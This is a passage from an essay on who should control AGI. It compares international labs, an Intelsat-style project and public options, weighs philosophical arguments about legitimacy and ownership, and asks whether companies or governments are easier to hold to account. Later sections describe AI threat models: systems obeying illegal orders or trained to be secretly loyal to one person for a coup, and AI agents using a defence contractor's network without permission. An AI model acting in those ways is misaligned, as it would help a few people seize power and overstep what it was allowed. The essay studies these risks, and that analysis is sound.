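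Money is the more immediate obstacle. *CERN for AI*, a proposal from the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, puts the cost of a European version at €30–35 billion over three years. The laboratory would have needed about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026, according to the think tank's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*.

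European governments have so far launched something much smaller. On 2 December 2026 seven of them, including France, Germany and Poland, announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory whose shareholder will be a consortium of states. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports resources of just over €1 billion for the first phase, including €800 million over five years from private partners, partly in computing time and engineering help. The governments are also considering lending it 100 million hours of processor time a year, which would keep about 11,400 processors running constantly. The think tank's figure is equivalent to 400,000 processors, since each GB200 superchip contains two.

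EFAI will study models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for scientists, and will choose its own projects. It doesn't claim to be building AGI. Even a small group of friendly governments moves slowly compared with AI companies. France, Germany and the European Commission had planned to launch a similar non-profit initiative in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Frontier AI initiative*. EFAI is due to start work in 2027, Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports.

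A joint laboratory can also leave countries out. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, a spokeswoman for the European Commission says the EU's own plans for a CERN for AI are normally aimed at EU countries. Switzerland, which hosts CERN but is not in the EU, might not be allowed to join.

### Intelsat and weighted votes

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, prefers the precedent of Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat is a useful case because satellites, like AI, had both commercial and strategic value, and because the United States was far ahead and could have acted alone.

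Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States didn't impose its own satellite system on other countries. The US government wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system on them would have undermined that aim. It also needed other countries' consent for ground stations. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed a temporary agreement that gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so the Americans needed some European support. Five years later, Intelsat's satellites covered the whole world.

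The United States had accepted in 1964 that it would have to renegotiate the Intelsat agreement. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of votes at 40 per cent. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, and its members privatised it in 2001.

MacAskill adapts this to AGI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). There would be nine founding members:

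- the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence
- the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips

The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that agreed not to train the most powerful models themselves would receive 10 per cent, half of it split equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries could vote. One or more existing companies would develop the AGI under contract.

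Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 per cent and the 10 per cent carried no votes, the United States would have about 78 per cent of the votes, and only the rule about founders would limit its control.

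MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include how the project divides its computing power among medicine, weapons and factories, so America's allies could often be outvoted on resource allocation.

Two safeguards would stop the United States from taking everything once AGI existed. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking it would take at least six of them. But a model must normally be decrypted before use, which would give the host a chance to copy it. The safeguards matter because the allies' bargaining power might not last. The United States needs Dutch machines to make advanced chips now, but an AGI with capable robots could eventually build its own.

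Intelsat is therefore good evidence that the United States can agree to share control of a valuable technology, but weaker evidence that it would later accept a smaller share. The United States lost some influence over telephone and television signals when it lost votes over satellites, but losing votes over superintelligence could mean losing control of its army and economy. MacAskill would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, but an American government might refuse to negotiate.

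He tentatively calls the plan the most desirable feasible option. Without close rivals, developers might have time to pause for safety reasons. But the lack of rivals would also concentrate power, and if the project's managers made a serious mistake, no competitor would be working on a better design.

### A public option

A government can build its own AI without stopping companies from building theirs. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023) argues that the only reliably democratic path to AGI includes a strong public developer, or "public option", alongside private ones. Lazar and Pascal see the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers computing power, as a start, but think it would need to be at least ten times as ambitious.

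Switzerland has built a small working example. In September 2025, its two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download, inspect and change. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from about 15 trillion fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each fragment, training it took about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold at which Bernie Sanders's bill would count a model as large.

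In 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. The consortium gets up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of Europe's shared public supercomputers for a year, according to FCT, Portugal's science funding agency. The public will pay for the computing, but an Italian company leads the consortium, so private engineers will make many of the choices.

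A modest public model can still be useful. If Harrow, the AI company from earlier examples, refused to serve a town, the town could run a public model instead. Researchers could study it without a company's permission, and officials who had built one would be harder for companies to mislead. But a public model would limit Harrow's prices and power only if it were nearly as good as Harrow's own. If a private company built AGI and its systems were far ahead, customers would have little use for the public alternative.

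### Comparing the models

The table compares the models as their supporters describe them. A rushed or poorly funded version of any of them could do much worse.

| Model | Speed | Feasibility | Who is represented | If the host state turned authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGI | Fast, since the companies exist | High, but the promise not to seize them is hard to secure | Shareholders, plus the host's voters through regulation | The company could resist in court and keep some assets abroad |
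| National project | Fast after a takeover, if staff stay | Low without a crisis | The host's citizens, if their representatives know enough | The ruler would already control the AGI |
| CERN-like laboratory | Slow | High for a small laboratory, low for a competitive one | Member governments | Other members could withdraw money and staff |
| Intelsat-based project | Slow, but faster with few founders | Low unless American leaders expect AGI soon | Mostly the United States, with allies on major decisions | Allies could shut down data centres |
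| Public option | Quick to start, slow to catch up | High on a small scale | The country's citizens, through its government | The ruler would control the public system and could still threaten private ones |

The last column matters most if AGI lets a ruler rule without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. OGI gives a company legal grounds to resist, but an authoritarian government might not need to seize it. It could threaten the managers, who live within its reach, and let the shareholders keep their dividends. Investors in Abu Dhabi or Japan might prefer this to a fight that destroyed the company.

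Foreigners in control of data centres would be harder to intimidate, and both Bostrom and MacAskill rely on some form of foreign control. But allied leaders would have to notice a takeover in time and be willing to shut down machines that their own hospitals and power grids might depend on. Letting any one country shut the machines down would be quicker, but a single hostile or careless government could then disable everyone's AGI. Requiring several countries to agree reduces that danger but gives an authoritarian ruler more time to copy the model.

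The two positions differ less in practice than in name. Bostrom expects an intelligence explosion to move too fast for ordinary lawmaking, so officials might have to work inside AGI Corp or even run it jointly with its owners. Under MacAskill's plan, companies would do the technical work under contract and could buy shares. Both plans have private engineers building the AGI under close government watch, but they differ on who could overrule the engineers.

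A country could also leave AGI to companies at first and decide in advance when to involve other governments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for a convention that would begin once AI passed agreed thresholds. The United States would pause the most advanced development for a month while countries drafted treaties. A pause like this would avoid creating a world monopoly before anyone knew whether one was necessary. But Intelsat's founders needed about two years to reach even their temporary agreement, so governments would have to settle most of the text before the month began.

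## Who has the right to decide

Under any of these models, somebody would make decisions about AGI that everyone else had to accept. Philosophers call the right to make such decisions legitimacy, and people claim it on different grounds. Some argue that the public helped to create AI and should therefore share in it. Others argue that whoever allocates most resources governs people, and so needs their consent. Owners can reply that they may use what they justly acquired as they choose. Another argument holds that nobody may govern by methods the governed can't understand. The consent argument gives the public its best claim to control, but it also limits what a government could do with AGI. The ownership argument supports a company's claim much better if the company has rivals than if it alone controls AGI.

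### Good results, popularity and the right to decide

Suppose Harrow, the imaginary AI company, takes over a country's hospitals and halves their waiting times, and 80 per cent of citizens approve. Citizens could still ask who gave its founder the right to run the hospitals. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) asks what the powerful use their power for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to use it at all. Good results answer only the first question. In his view, people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

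Some philosophers think competence is enough to give someone the right to decide. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, holds that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. A process that respected everyone but predictably led to disaster would be legitimate if only procedures mattered.

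*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) distinguishes normative legitimacy (whether an institution deserves its authority) from sociological legitimacy (whether people accept that authority). A dictator who controls the news can be widely accepted without deserving authority. Acceptance still matters in practice, because institutions can lose it. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, compares it to a shared stock that institutions run down when, for example, they issue AI-drafted rulings that no human has checked.

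### Made from everyone's knowledge

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that the companies built AI from books, songs, code, research and conversations spanning generations. He quotes Sam Altman as saying that AI models learned from humanity's "collective experience, knowledge". His argument has these steps:

1. AI companies built their systems from humanity's accumulated knowledge.
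2. That knowledge is a public resource.
3. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it.
4. So the public should share in the wealth that AI generates.

Sanders also concludes that the public should have votes and board seats, so that it can block harmful decisions.

The companies needed this knowledge, but they also needed chips, electricity, engineers and a great deal of investors' money. Very few people could turn Wikipedia into a leading AI model, even though anyone can read it.

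It is more doubtful that using knowledge means owing something for it. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* objects that influence doesn't create ownership and that use doesn't create a debt. All new technology draws on older inventions. A baker uses arithmetic and recipes that other people worked out, but she doesn't owe the public half her bakery. Sanders compares knowledge to oil, which Norway and Alaska treat as public wealth, but burning oil uses it up, whereas training a model on a book leaves the book available to everyone.

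Sanders could reply that bakers don't copy millions of works without permission or payment, as he accuses AI companies of doing. If that was wrong, the companies owe compensation to the writers and artists whose work they copied, rather than an equal payment to every citizen. A novelist would have a much larger claim than someone who never published anything, and a fair licence fee would settle these claims.

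A stronger version of the argument starts from the fact that people now dead created most of this knowledge. If AGI produced enormous profits, much of the gain would come from inherited knowledge that no investor paid for, and it is hard to see why the company that reached AGI a few months before its rivals should keep all of that gain. This seems to me a reasonable case for taxing very large profits.

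 It would apply to any company that made a fortune from inherited knowledge, not only to AI companies.

Even this version is a better argument for a share of income than for a share of control. A songwriter earns royalties when a radio station plays her song, but she doesn't choose the rest of the playlist. If humanity jointly owned its knowledge, it might be entitled to set terms for training AI on that knowledge, but that wouldn't entitle it to decide where Harrow builds factories.

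The argument from collective knowledge also applies to a much larger group than Americans. Sanders says that the wealth from AI must benefit humanity, but his fund would pay only Americans. If the $350 billion a year that his office expects went to everyone in the world, each person would receive about $43, instead of the $1,020 each American would receive from the fund. Americans could defend a larger share because they regulate and protect the companies, but that argument doesn't rest on collective knowledge.

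### When allocation becomes government

Sanders's better reason for public control is that AI will affect everyone's life. A fuller version of this argument runs:

1. Whoever allocates most of a country's resources can decide how its people live.
2. If people can't escape that power, it is a form of government.
3. Government is legitimate only with the consent of the governed.
4. So whoever allocates most resources needs the consent of the people affected.

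The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar case about employers in *Private Government* (2017). Bosses give orders, watch their staff and can punish them for what they say outside work, yet staff usually have no vote on who the bosses are. She argues that early supporters of free markets, such as Adam Smith and Thomas Paine, expected most people to work for themselves. Then the Industrial Revolution made large factories cheaper to run than small workshops, and most people became employees.

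Anderson's argument is about workers, and Harrow would have very few. After AGI, the people under its power would mainly be those who depended on it for food, electricity and medicine. Lazar's definition of governing, which is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works, covers them too. Under this definition, Harrow would govern people if it set rules they had to follow to keep their electricity, but not if it declined to build a cinema.

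The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why this would be objectionable even if Harrow behaved well. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, or not being subject to another person's unchecked will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Harrow's customers would be in a similar position if its founder could cut them off at any time.

The obvious objection is that customers and workers can leave. Suppose Harrow provides a household with supplies worth $30,000 a year to it. If Harrow is the only supplier, and the household could obtain only $5,000 worth without it, Harrow can impose conditions that cost the household almost $25,000 a year before leaving becomes worthwhile. It could demand that the household hand over its data or stay silent about the company. If Harrow has four equally good rivals and switching costs $1,000, the household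 will leave over any condition that costs it more than that. For this reason, Pettit himself regards competitive markets as largely free of domination.

Reason gives Facebook as an example of customers leaving. Politicians had treated its dominance as permanent, but the share of American teenagers using it fell from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022. However, some of those who left probably moved to Instagram, which has the same owner. Teenagers also lose almost nothing by leaving Facebook, and it would be harder to leave the company that runs the power grid.

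Five rivals might also offer much the same terms. According to American Affairs, Anderson warns that workers who leave one employer will find only competing dictatorships. If all five companies ran on one developer's AI model, that developer could impose a condition on every company's customers. People without income would have no purchases to take elsewhere, so no company would fear losing them. And customers can't change the overall direction of an economy by switching suppliers. If all five companies found it more profitable to send electricity to data centres than to homes, every household would face higher bills whichever company it chose.

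The argument is therefore very strong against a single dominant supplier, and weaker but still serious against five. It supports a share of control, but doesn't address who should get the profits. It doesn't require public ownership, because a government could instead break Harrow up, or make it serve everyone on equal terms and let citizens appeal against its decisions. The claim would belong to the people Harrow governs, wherever they live. If an American company ran most of Kenya's economy, Kenyans would have a better claim than Americans to a say in its decisions there.

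A public allocator would have the same power and would need consent just as much. Citizens can't change states as easily as they change shops, and someone who loses every vote may feel as dominated by the majority as by Harrow. Lovén points out that when a public cooperative shares out computing power, whoever writes its rules becomes the new gatekeeper. Lazar doubts that anyone could remove every possibility of domination, but he would reduce the risk of wrongful interference through limits on power, fair procedures, appeals and a way to replace the people in charge. An elected government could meet these conditions, but elections alone wouldn't ensure it.

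### The only water hole in the desert

Supporters of private control can answer that the public has no right to vote on what other people own. The best-known version of this argument comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Applied to AI, it runs:

1. People may use what they justly acquired as they choose, provided they respect other people's rights.
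2. The owners of AI companies justly acquired their companies.
3. So the owners may decide what their AI does, and nobody may take that control without their consent.

In Nozick's main example, a million basketball fans each willingly pay 25 cents extra to watch a star player. He ends up $250,000 richer, and Nozick asks what injustice anyone could complain of. An AI company's founder could make the same argument about customers who paid for its products.

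*Equality and Freedom in the Workplace* (Anderson, 2022) describes how defenders of laissez-faire extend this reasoning to regulation. They think workers and employers bargain independently of the state, so they see a law on working hours or safety as interference with contracts and property. But owners also rely on the state's courts and police to enforce their claims. Weithman's account of taxes and regulations implies that law helps to define what an owner owns. If so, a rule against cutting off a town's electricity needn't take anything from Harrow.

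Sanders's complaint about copying is stronger here than in his own argument. Nozick held that past injustices call for rectification, so owners who built a company partly on stolen work can't simply claim to have acquired it justly. But rectification would probably require them to compensate the people they wronged, not to give the public control.

Nozick also accepted a limit on ownership, which he adapted from John Locke. Nobody may acquire something if doing so leaves others worse off than if it had stayed free for everyone to use. A person may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. But a researcher who invents a medicine may refuse to sell it, because the medicine wouldn't exist without her, so nobody has lost anything they had before.

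Sole control of AGI is a hard case because it resembles both examples. AGI is an invention, so a company that kept it to itself would seem to be in the researcher's position. Even the loss of wages might not count against the company, since Nozick didn't think competing with a seller wrongs him. But AGI would need land, energy and minerals, which nobody invented. Nozick thought the limit applied to purchases as well as to first acquisition, so nobody could buy up all the drinking water, even from willing sellers. By the same reasoning, Harrow would exceed the limit if it bought nearly all the farmland and power stations, and a farmer who had lived on $20,000 a year could then make only $8,000.

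Harrow's claim would also go too far if it stopped others from inventing AGI themselves. Nozick thought an inventor had no right to exclude people who made the same discovery independently, and suggested limiting patents to roughly the time an independent discovery would have taken. If a rival would have built AGI a year after Harrow, Harrow's claim to sole ownership would last about a year. Under this theory, a company that used its lead to sabotage its rivals or buy up all the chips would have no claim to ownership.

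Even then, Harrow might only have to pay the farmer $12,000 a year to restore her old standard of living, and could keep control of everything else. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with a world in which nobody owns the resource. The farmer might be far better off if she and Harrow owned the land jointly, and it isn't obvious why that possibility shouldn't count. Without an answer to Cohen, the property argument gives a sole controller of AGI a weak claim to most of the benefits, though it gives a much stronger claim to a company that has rivals and doesn't control land or energy.

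### Decisions that nobody can follow

An allocator could have public consent and still make decisions that no citizen understands. Danaher calls government that relies on algorithms in this way "algocracy". He doesn't mean a takeover by machines. His concern is that public officials will gradually defer to systems that work well and become too complex to follow. He argues:

1. Legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it.
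2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so books end up beside kitchenware and workers need the software to find anything. They know that the system saves space, but they couldn't run the warehouse without it. Danaher fears that people could come to depend on software in the same way for public decisions. He thinks citizens must be able to question the factors a system uses, not just know its general purpose, such as catching tax evaders.

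Lazar sets a more achievable standard, which is that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether officials are using their power properly, even if she doesn't understand every technical detail. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. If one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you can't know whether she has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has therefore failed to give her any.

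Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how explanations can expose an automated system's mistakes. The system sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits, and many of the notices were wrong. A lawsuit revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. To see the mistake, people needed to know which rule the system used and who had approved it, not how a neural network works.

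Many people would accept a system they couldn't understand if it worked better, as patients accept drugs that doctors can't fully explain. Lazar replies that doctors can test a drug in trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors and want the same outcome as they do. If an AI divided a national budget, trials could show how quickly it delivered steel, but not whether the steel should have gone to hospitals or power stations, because citizens want different things. An opaque AI is therefore easier to accept for logistics than for setting priorities.

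People can't always explain their own decisions either. But Lazar points out that a human official can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her, without revealing her private thoughts. An AI allocator could meet the same standard if its designers kept the necessary records.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes government illegitimate when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, but isn't wrong in itself. Volkov adds that algorithms don't seem to have such duties. That may be true, but the government or company that put the algorithm in charge still has them. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, fears that autonomous AI will escape legal control in both democracies and dictatorships, partly because an AI isn't a legal person. Courts could still punish its operator,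 so this worry is most serious for systems that nobody operates or can shut down.

Danaher doubts that human review, the usual remedy, would be enough. Most citizens and judges could not check a complex system themselves, so they would depend on experts, and power would shift from the algorithm to the experts who interpret it. *Beyond transparency* similarly warns that publishing how a system works can leave citizens dependent on AI specialists. Giving everyone an AI assistant to explain the allocator would help only if people had reason to trust the assistant.

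The transparency argument counts against a public allocator at least as much as against Harrow, because Danaher wrote it about public decisions. If 80 per cent of voters approved an AI planner whose priorities nobody could trace, they would not know what they had authorised. Lazar compares relying on such a system to living by horoscopes. A person who lives that way may get good results by luck, but she directs her own life less than someone who understands her choices.

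Markets are also hard to understand, since nobody can fully explain why steel costs what it does. Lazar's argument doesn't count against them, because it concerns the power of some people over others, and in a competitive market no single person sets the price. Harrow could use this defence while it was one steel buyer among thousands, but not if its own software decided who got most of the steel.

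Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms. Algorithms can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss, and careful designers may be able to make them less biased than officials. He sees a trade-off between these benefits and people's understanding of how decisions are made. Citizens who set minimums and limits for an AI allocator could keep some of that understanding by writing these rules in plain language and having the AI keep a record that lets outsiders check whether its decisions follow them.

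### Rawls's alternatives to the welfare state

In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), the American philosopher John Rawls considered both income and control in asking which kinds of economy could be just. He rejected laissez-faire capitalism and a centrally commanded economy under one party. He also rejected welfare-state capitalism, which redistributes income to give everyone a decent minimum but lets a small group own nearly all the productive assets and so control the economy and much of politics.

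Rawls thought two systems could be just. In a property-owning democracy, the state keeps capital and education widely spread from the start, so it has less need to redistribute income later. In liberal socialism, society owns the means of production, but firms still compete in markets, citizens have full political rights, and workers may elect their managers. He thought the choice should depend on a country's history and traditions.

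Nobody designed the proposals for AGI to fit these categories, so the matches are rough.

| Arrangement | Closest of Rawls's systems | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI companies that give money away | Laissez-faire capitalism | Recipients have no right to the money |
| Private AI companies taxed to fund a UBI | Welfare-state capitalism | Citizens get income but not control |
| A 5 per cent public stake without votes | Welfare-state capitalism | Founders and investors still decide |
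| OGI with today's share ownership | Welfare-state capitalism, if governments tax the gains | Most people own few shares or none |
| Voting shares for every citizen | Property-owning democracy | Citizens hold both income and control |
| Sanders's half stake | Between welfare-state capitalism and liberal socialism | A public commission shares control with private owners |
| Competing public AI companies in a democracy | Liberal socialism | The public owns the firms, but markets remain |
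| One public AI that plans everything | A command economy, though possibly with elections | One authority replaces the market |

Harrow's citizens own shares that carry no votes. Rawls's objection to the welfare state therefore still applies to Harrow, even though share ownership might make it look like a property-owning democracy.

AGI would also remove some of the conditions Rawls relied on. Under liberal socialism, workers elect their company's managers, so a company with no workers would need other voters, perhaps customers or everyone in the region. A property-owning democracy spreads education as well as capital because skills give people income and independence. If wages fell from 60 per cent of income to 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, a good education would protect people much less, and the state would have to spread ownership of capital far more widely to give them the same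 independence.

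## Whether a company or a government would be harder to hold to account

Someone with the right to control AGI could still misuse it, so other people would need a way to hold that person to account. They would have to find out what the person did, judge it against some standard, and then penalize the person or remove them from power. If one of these steps fails, the others achieve little. A company is usually easier to hold to account than a government, as long as it has rivals and the state is willing to enforce the law against it. But a company with AGI might outcompete its rivals, and AI could make both executives and rulers less dependent on people who can refuse their orders.

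### Cutting off a region

Suppose Harrow, the imaginary AI company, serves a region with two million of the country's 50 million people. The regional council introduces a tax on data centres. Harrow's founder cuts the region off to discourage other councils from introducing one, but the company blames a technical fault. Warehouses stop and hospitals can't schedule operations.

Customers would notice within minutes, but they wouldn't know the real reason. A company could also punish people less visibly. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that it could give disfavoured customers worse AI agents, and that they might struggle to prove it. A court could make Harrow hand over its records, but they would help only if they showed who gave the order. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household whose AI agents improve its internet connection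 by using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI investigates, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

Even with good records, a court might not be able to find that Harrow had done anything wrong by ending the service, because Harrow's contracts might let it suspend service whenever it likes. Competition law might limit what a dominant company could do, but otherwise Parliament would need to have passed a law requiring Harrow to serve everyone.

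The region's quickest way to make Harrow pay would be to switch to another supplier. If a rival could take over within a week, Harrow would lose the region's business and alarm its customers elsewhere. Without a rival, the region would depend on the state to make Harrow pay, because Harrow's other shareholders can't outvote the founder.

The state could fine Harrow, but the fine would have to be large. Suppose the cut-off costs Harrow $0.5 billion in lost profit but saves it $3 billion by deterring other councils from taxing it. If there is a one-in-four chance that anyone proves what Harrow did, the fine must exceed $10 billion to make the cut-off unprofitable on average. If proof were certain, a fine of just over $2.5 billion would be enough.

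Now suppose the government owns the AI, and the prime minister cuts the region off because it voted for the opposition. The government also blames a technical fault. Journalists and opposition politicians could investigate, and many countries have laws that give citizens access to official records. But the government could classify the records on national security grounds. A company can call its records trade secrets, but a judge can usually still read them.

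It would be easier to show that a government had done wrong than that a company had. Most democracies forbid their governments to withhold public services from people because of how they voted, whereas a company can often choose its customers.

The government would be harder to hold to account. The region's people couldn't switch suppliers if the state ran the only one. They are 4 per cent of the population, so the government could win the next election even if all of them voted against it. Voters elsewhere might vote against it too, especially if they feared being next, but the election could be years away. Parliament could remove the prime minister sooner, but the prime minister's party would probably have a majority there.

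A court could order the government to restore the service, but the officials who would have to obey the order work for the government. Courts are also sometimes reluctant to issue such orders. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct in federal agencies. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them.

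A company is easier to hold to account mainly because the government can force it to obey a court. If Harrow ignores a ruling, the government can send the police, but nobody has the force to make the government itself comply. This difference would disappear if the government depended on Harrow too much to punish it. A minister might hesitate to fine the company that runs the country's hospitals and air defences.

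People in other countries would have even less protection. Carvalho thinks American AI companies could come to supply much of the world's cognitive work and could withdraw it from a country that displeased them, which he compares to a national strike. The people affected couldn't vote in American elections, and their courts might have no power over the companies' managers or data centres. These people would be in the same position if the US government owned the AI.

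### Whether one company would pull ahead

Because rivals are so useful to Harrow's customers, it matters whether a company with AGI would have any. Some industries are natural monopolies, in which one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). Railways are the usual example, because a second track between two towns costs a great deal and may carry few extra passengers.

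AI seems to have similar costs, since training a model is expensive but each answer is cheap to produce. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) adds that one or a few companies already dominate parts of the AI supply chain. A company with many users can also collect more data, use it to improve its model, and so attract more users.

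Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small compared with what customers will pay. They describe a company that spends $1 billion training a model and $5 billion running it, and earns over $10 billion. By the formula, this could still be a natural monopoly, because one company would spend $6 billion to serve everyone, while two would spend $7 billion between them, since each would have to train its own model. But the extra $1 billion is small enough that a second company could afford to compete.

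A competitor can also save money by waiting. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million, not counting the cost of the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion would cost $125 million to match after two years and about $16 million after four.

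They doubt that user data will protect the leaders either. Companies now improve their models largely by having them attempt problems whose answers software can check, so well-designed problems matter more than having many users. Customers also want different things from AI, and some may pay for two models because one is better at coding and the other at mathematics.

The industry's recent history supports part of this argument. Goldstein and Salib point out that in the two to three years before they wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each plausibly had the best model at some point. Developers such as Meta and DeepSeek also kept releasing downloadable models that would have led the field six months earlier. Benchmark scores don't show whether such a model could replace Harrow's in a hospital, so it is hard to say how much a six-month gap matters.

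The argument would be much weaker if AI greatly accelerated AI research. Being six months behind is tolerable at today's pace, but if AI made research ten times as fast, the leader would make five years' worth of today's progress in that time. Its rivals could speed up too once they had similar systems, but by then the leader might have bought most of the available chips. It might also keep its best model for internal use, so that rivals could no longer learn from it. But experiments need computing power, so even brilliant AI researchers might have to wait for more data centres.

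One company could also gain control over AI without building the best model. According to Carvalho, the Taiwanese company TSMC made 92 per cent of the world's most advanced processors in early 2025, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that print them. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a cloud company that favours its own AI models over those of competitors who rent its computers. Goldstein and Salib leave these markets out of their main argument, though they note that Google now challenges Nvidia with its own chips.

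Competition might also limit AI companies' profits more than their power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue. Competition has reduced their profit margins to 1 per cent, so each makes $100 billion in profit. Investors would receive little of the wealth that AI created, but the four companies would still do about 6 per cent of the world's work. If one of them cut off a region, the other three could help only if they had enough spare computing power.

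### When leaders need fewer people

Today, an order to cut off two million people would pass through hundreds of managers and technicians, any of whom could refuse it or tell a journalist. If the order needs the cooperation of 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing or leaking it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If it needs only Harrow's twelve engineers, that chance rises to 89 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real people influence one another and a leader can choose loyal staff. But replacing most of the staff with obedient AI would make the order easier to carry out and to keep secret.

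Rulers depend on cooperation too. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, and their coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing soldiers and officials. They are most concerned about three situations:

- AI systems obey a head of state or chief executive even when the orders are illegal.
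- Someone trains AI systems to be secretly loyal to one person, and they keep that loyalty after other organisations start using them.
- A few people have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

Either a government or a company could use advanced AI to prepare a coup. A president could demand that the army's AI systems be loyal to the president, and a company could sell the army systems that were secretly loyal to its founder. A coup would still be difficult while people controlled most weapons and other groups had good AI of their own. Democracies could keep it difficult by leaving people in charge of their armed forces, but a government that feared a faster, automated enemy might be reluctant to leave them in charge.

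People could also lose control without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed human participation. Companies might replace workers with AI because their competitors had done so. Governments would then get more of their revenue from AI companies and might listen to them more closely. AI would also write more of what people read and watch, which could change what they wanted from their governments. Each change might seem sensible, but together they could leave people with little influence over the economy, culture or government.

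This would be very hard to prevent through accountability, because there might be nobody to blame. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly notes that when harms arise from many organisations' use of AI, responsibility is spread too widely for the usual methods of accountability to work. Voters could act while they still had influence, though, and AI might help them by making budgets and contracts easier to read. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on how far institutions serve people because they need them, rather than because voters or laws require it.

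Carvalho expects the most trouble if companies and governments stop being separate. In his worst case, which he does not claim is likely, governments that want economic growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They also fund these companies and protect them from spies. With cheap money and few rules, the companies buy their suppliers and customers. They can also exploit businesses they don't own. For example, a law firm that has replaced its staff with AI can't easily rehire them, so an AI company could raise its prices until it took most of the firm's profit. Eventually the AI companies and the security services form what Carvalho calls an "AI complex".

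In that case, the region would lose the main advantage of having a private supplier. The government would have little reason to punish Harrow for an outage that suited them both, and Harrow would have little reason to expose the government's abuses.

Carvalho goes further and imagines rich families who barely need the rest of society. A family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which grow its food, clean its house and make its clothes. The family buys and sells very little, so the government can't collect income or sales tax from it. This part of the scenario seems less plausible, because the robots would need chips and minerals from many other producers, and a government could tax the family's land or machines without waiting for a sale. The government would still have to be strong enough to collect the tax.

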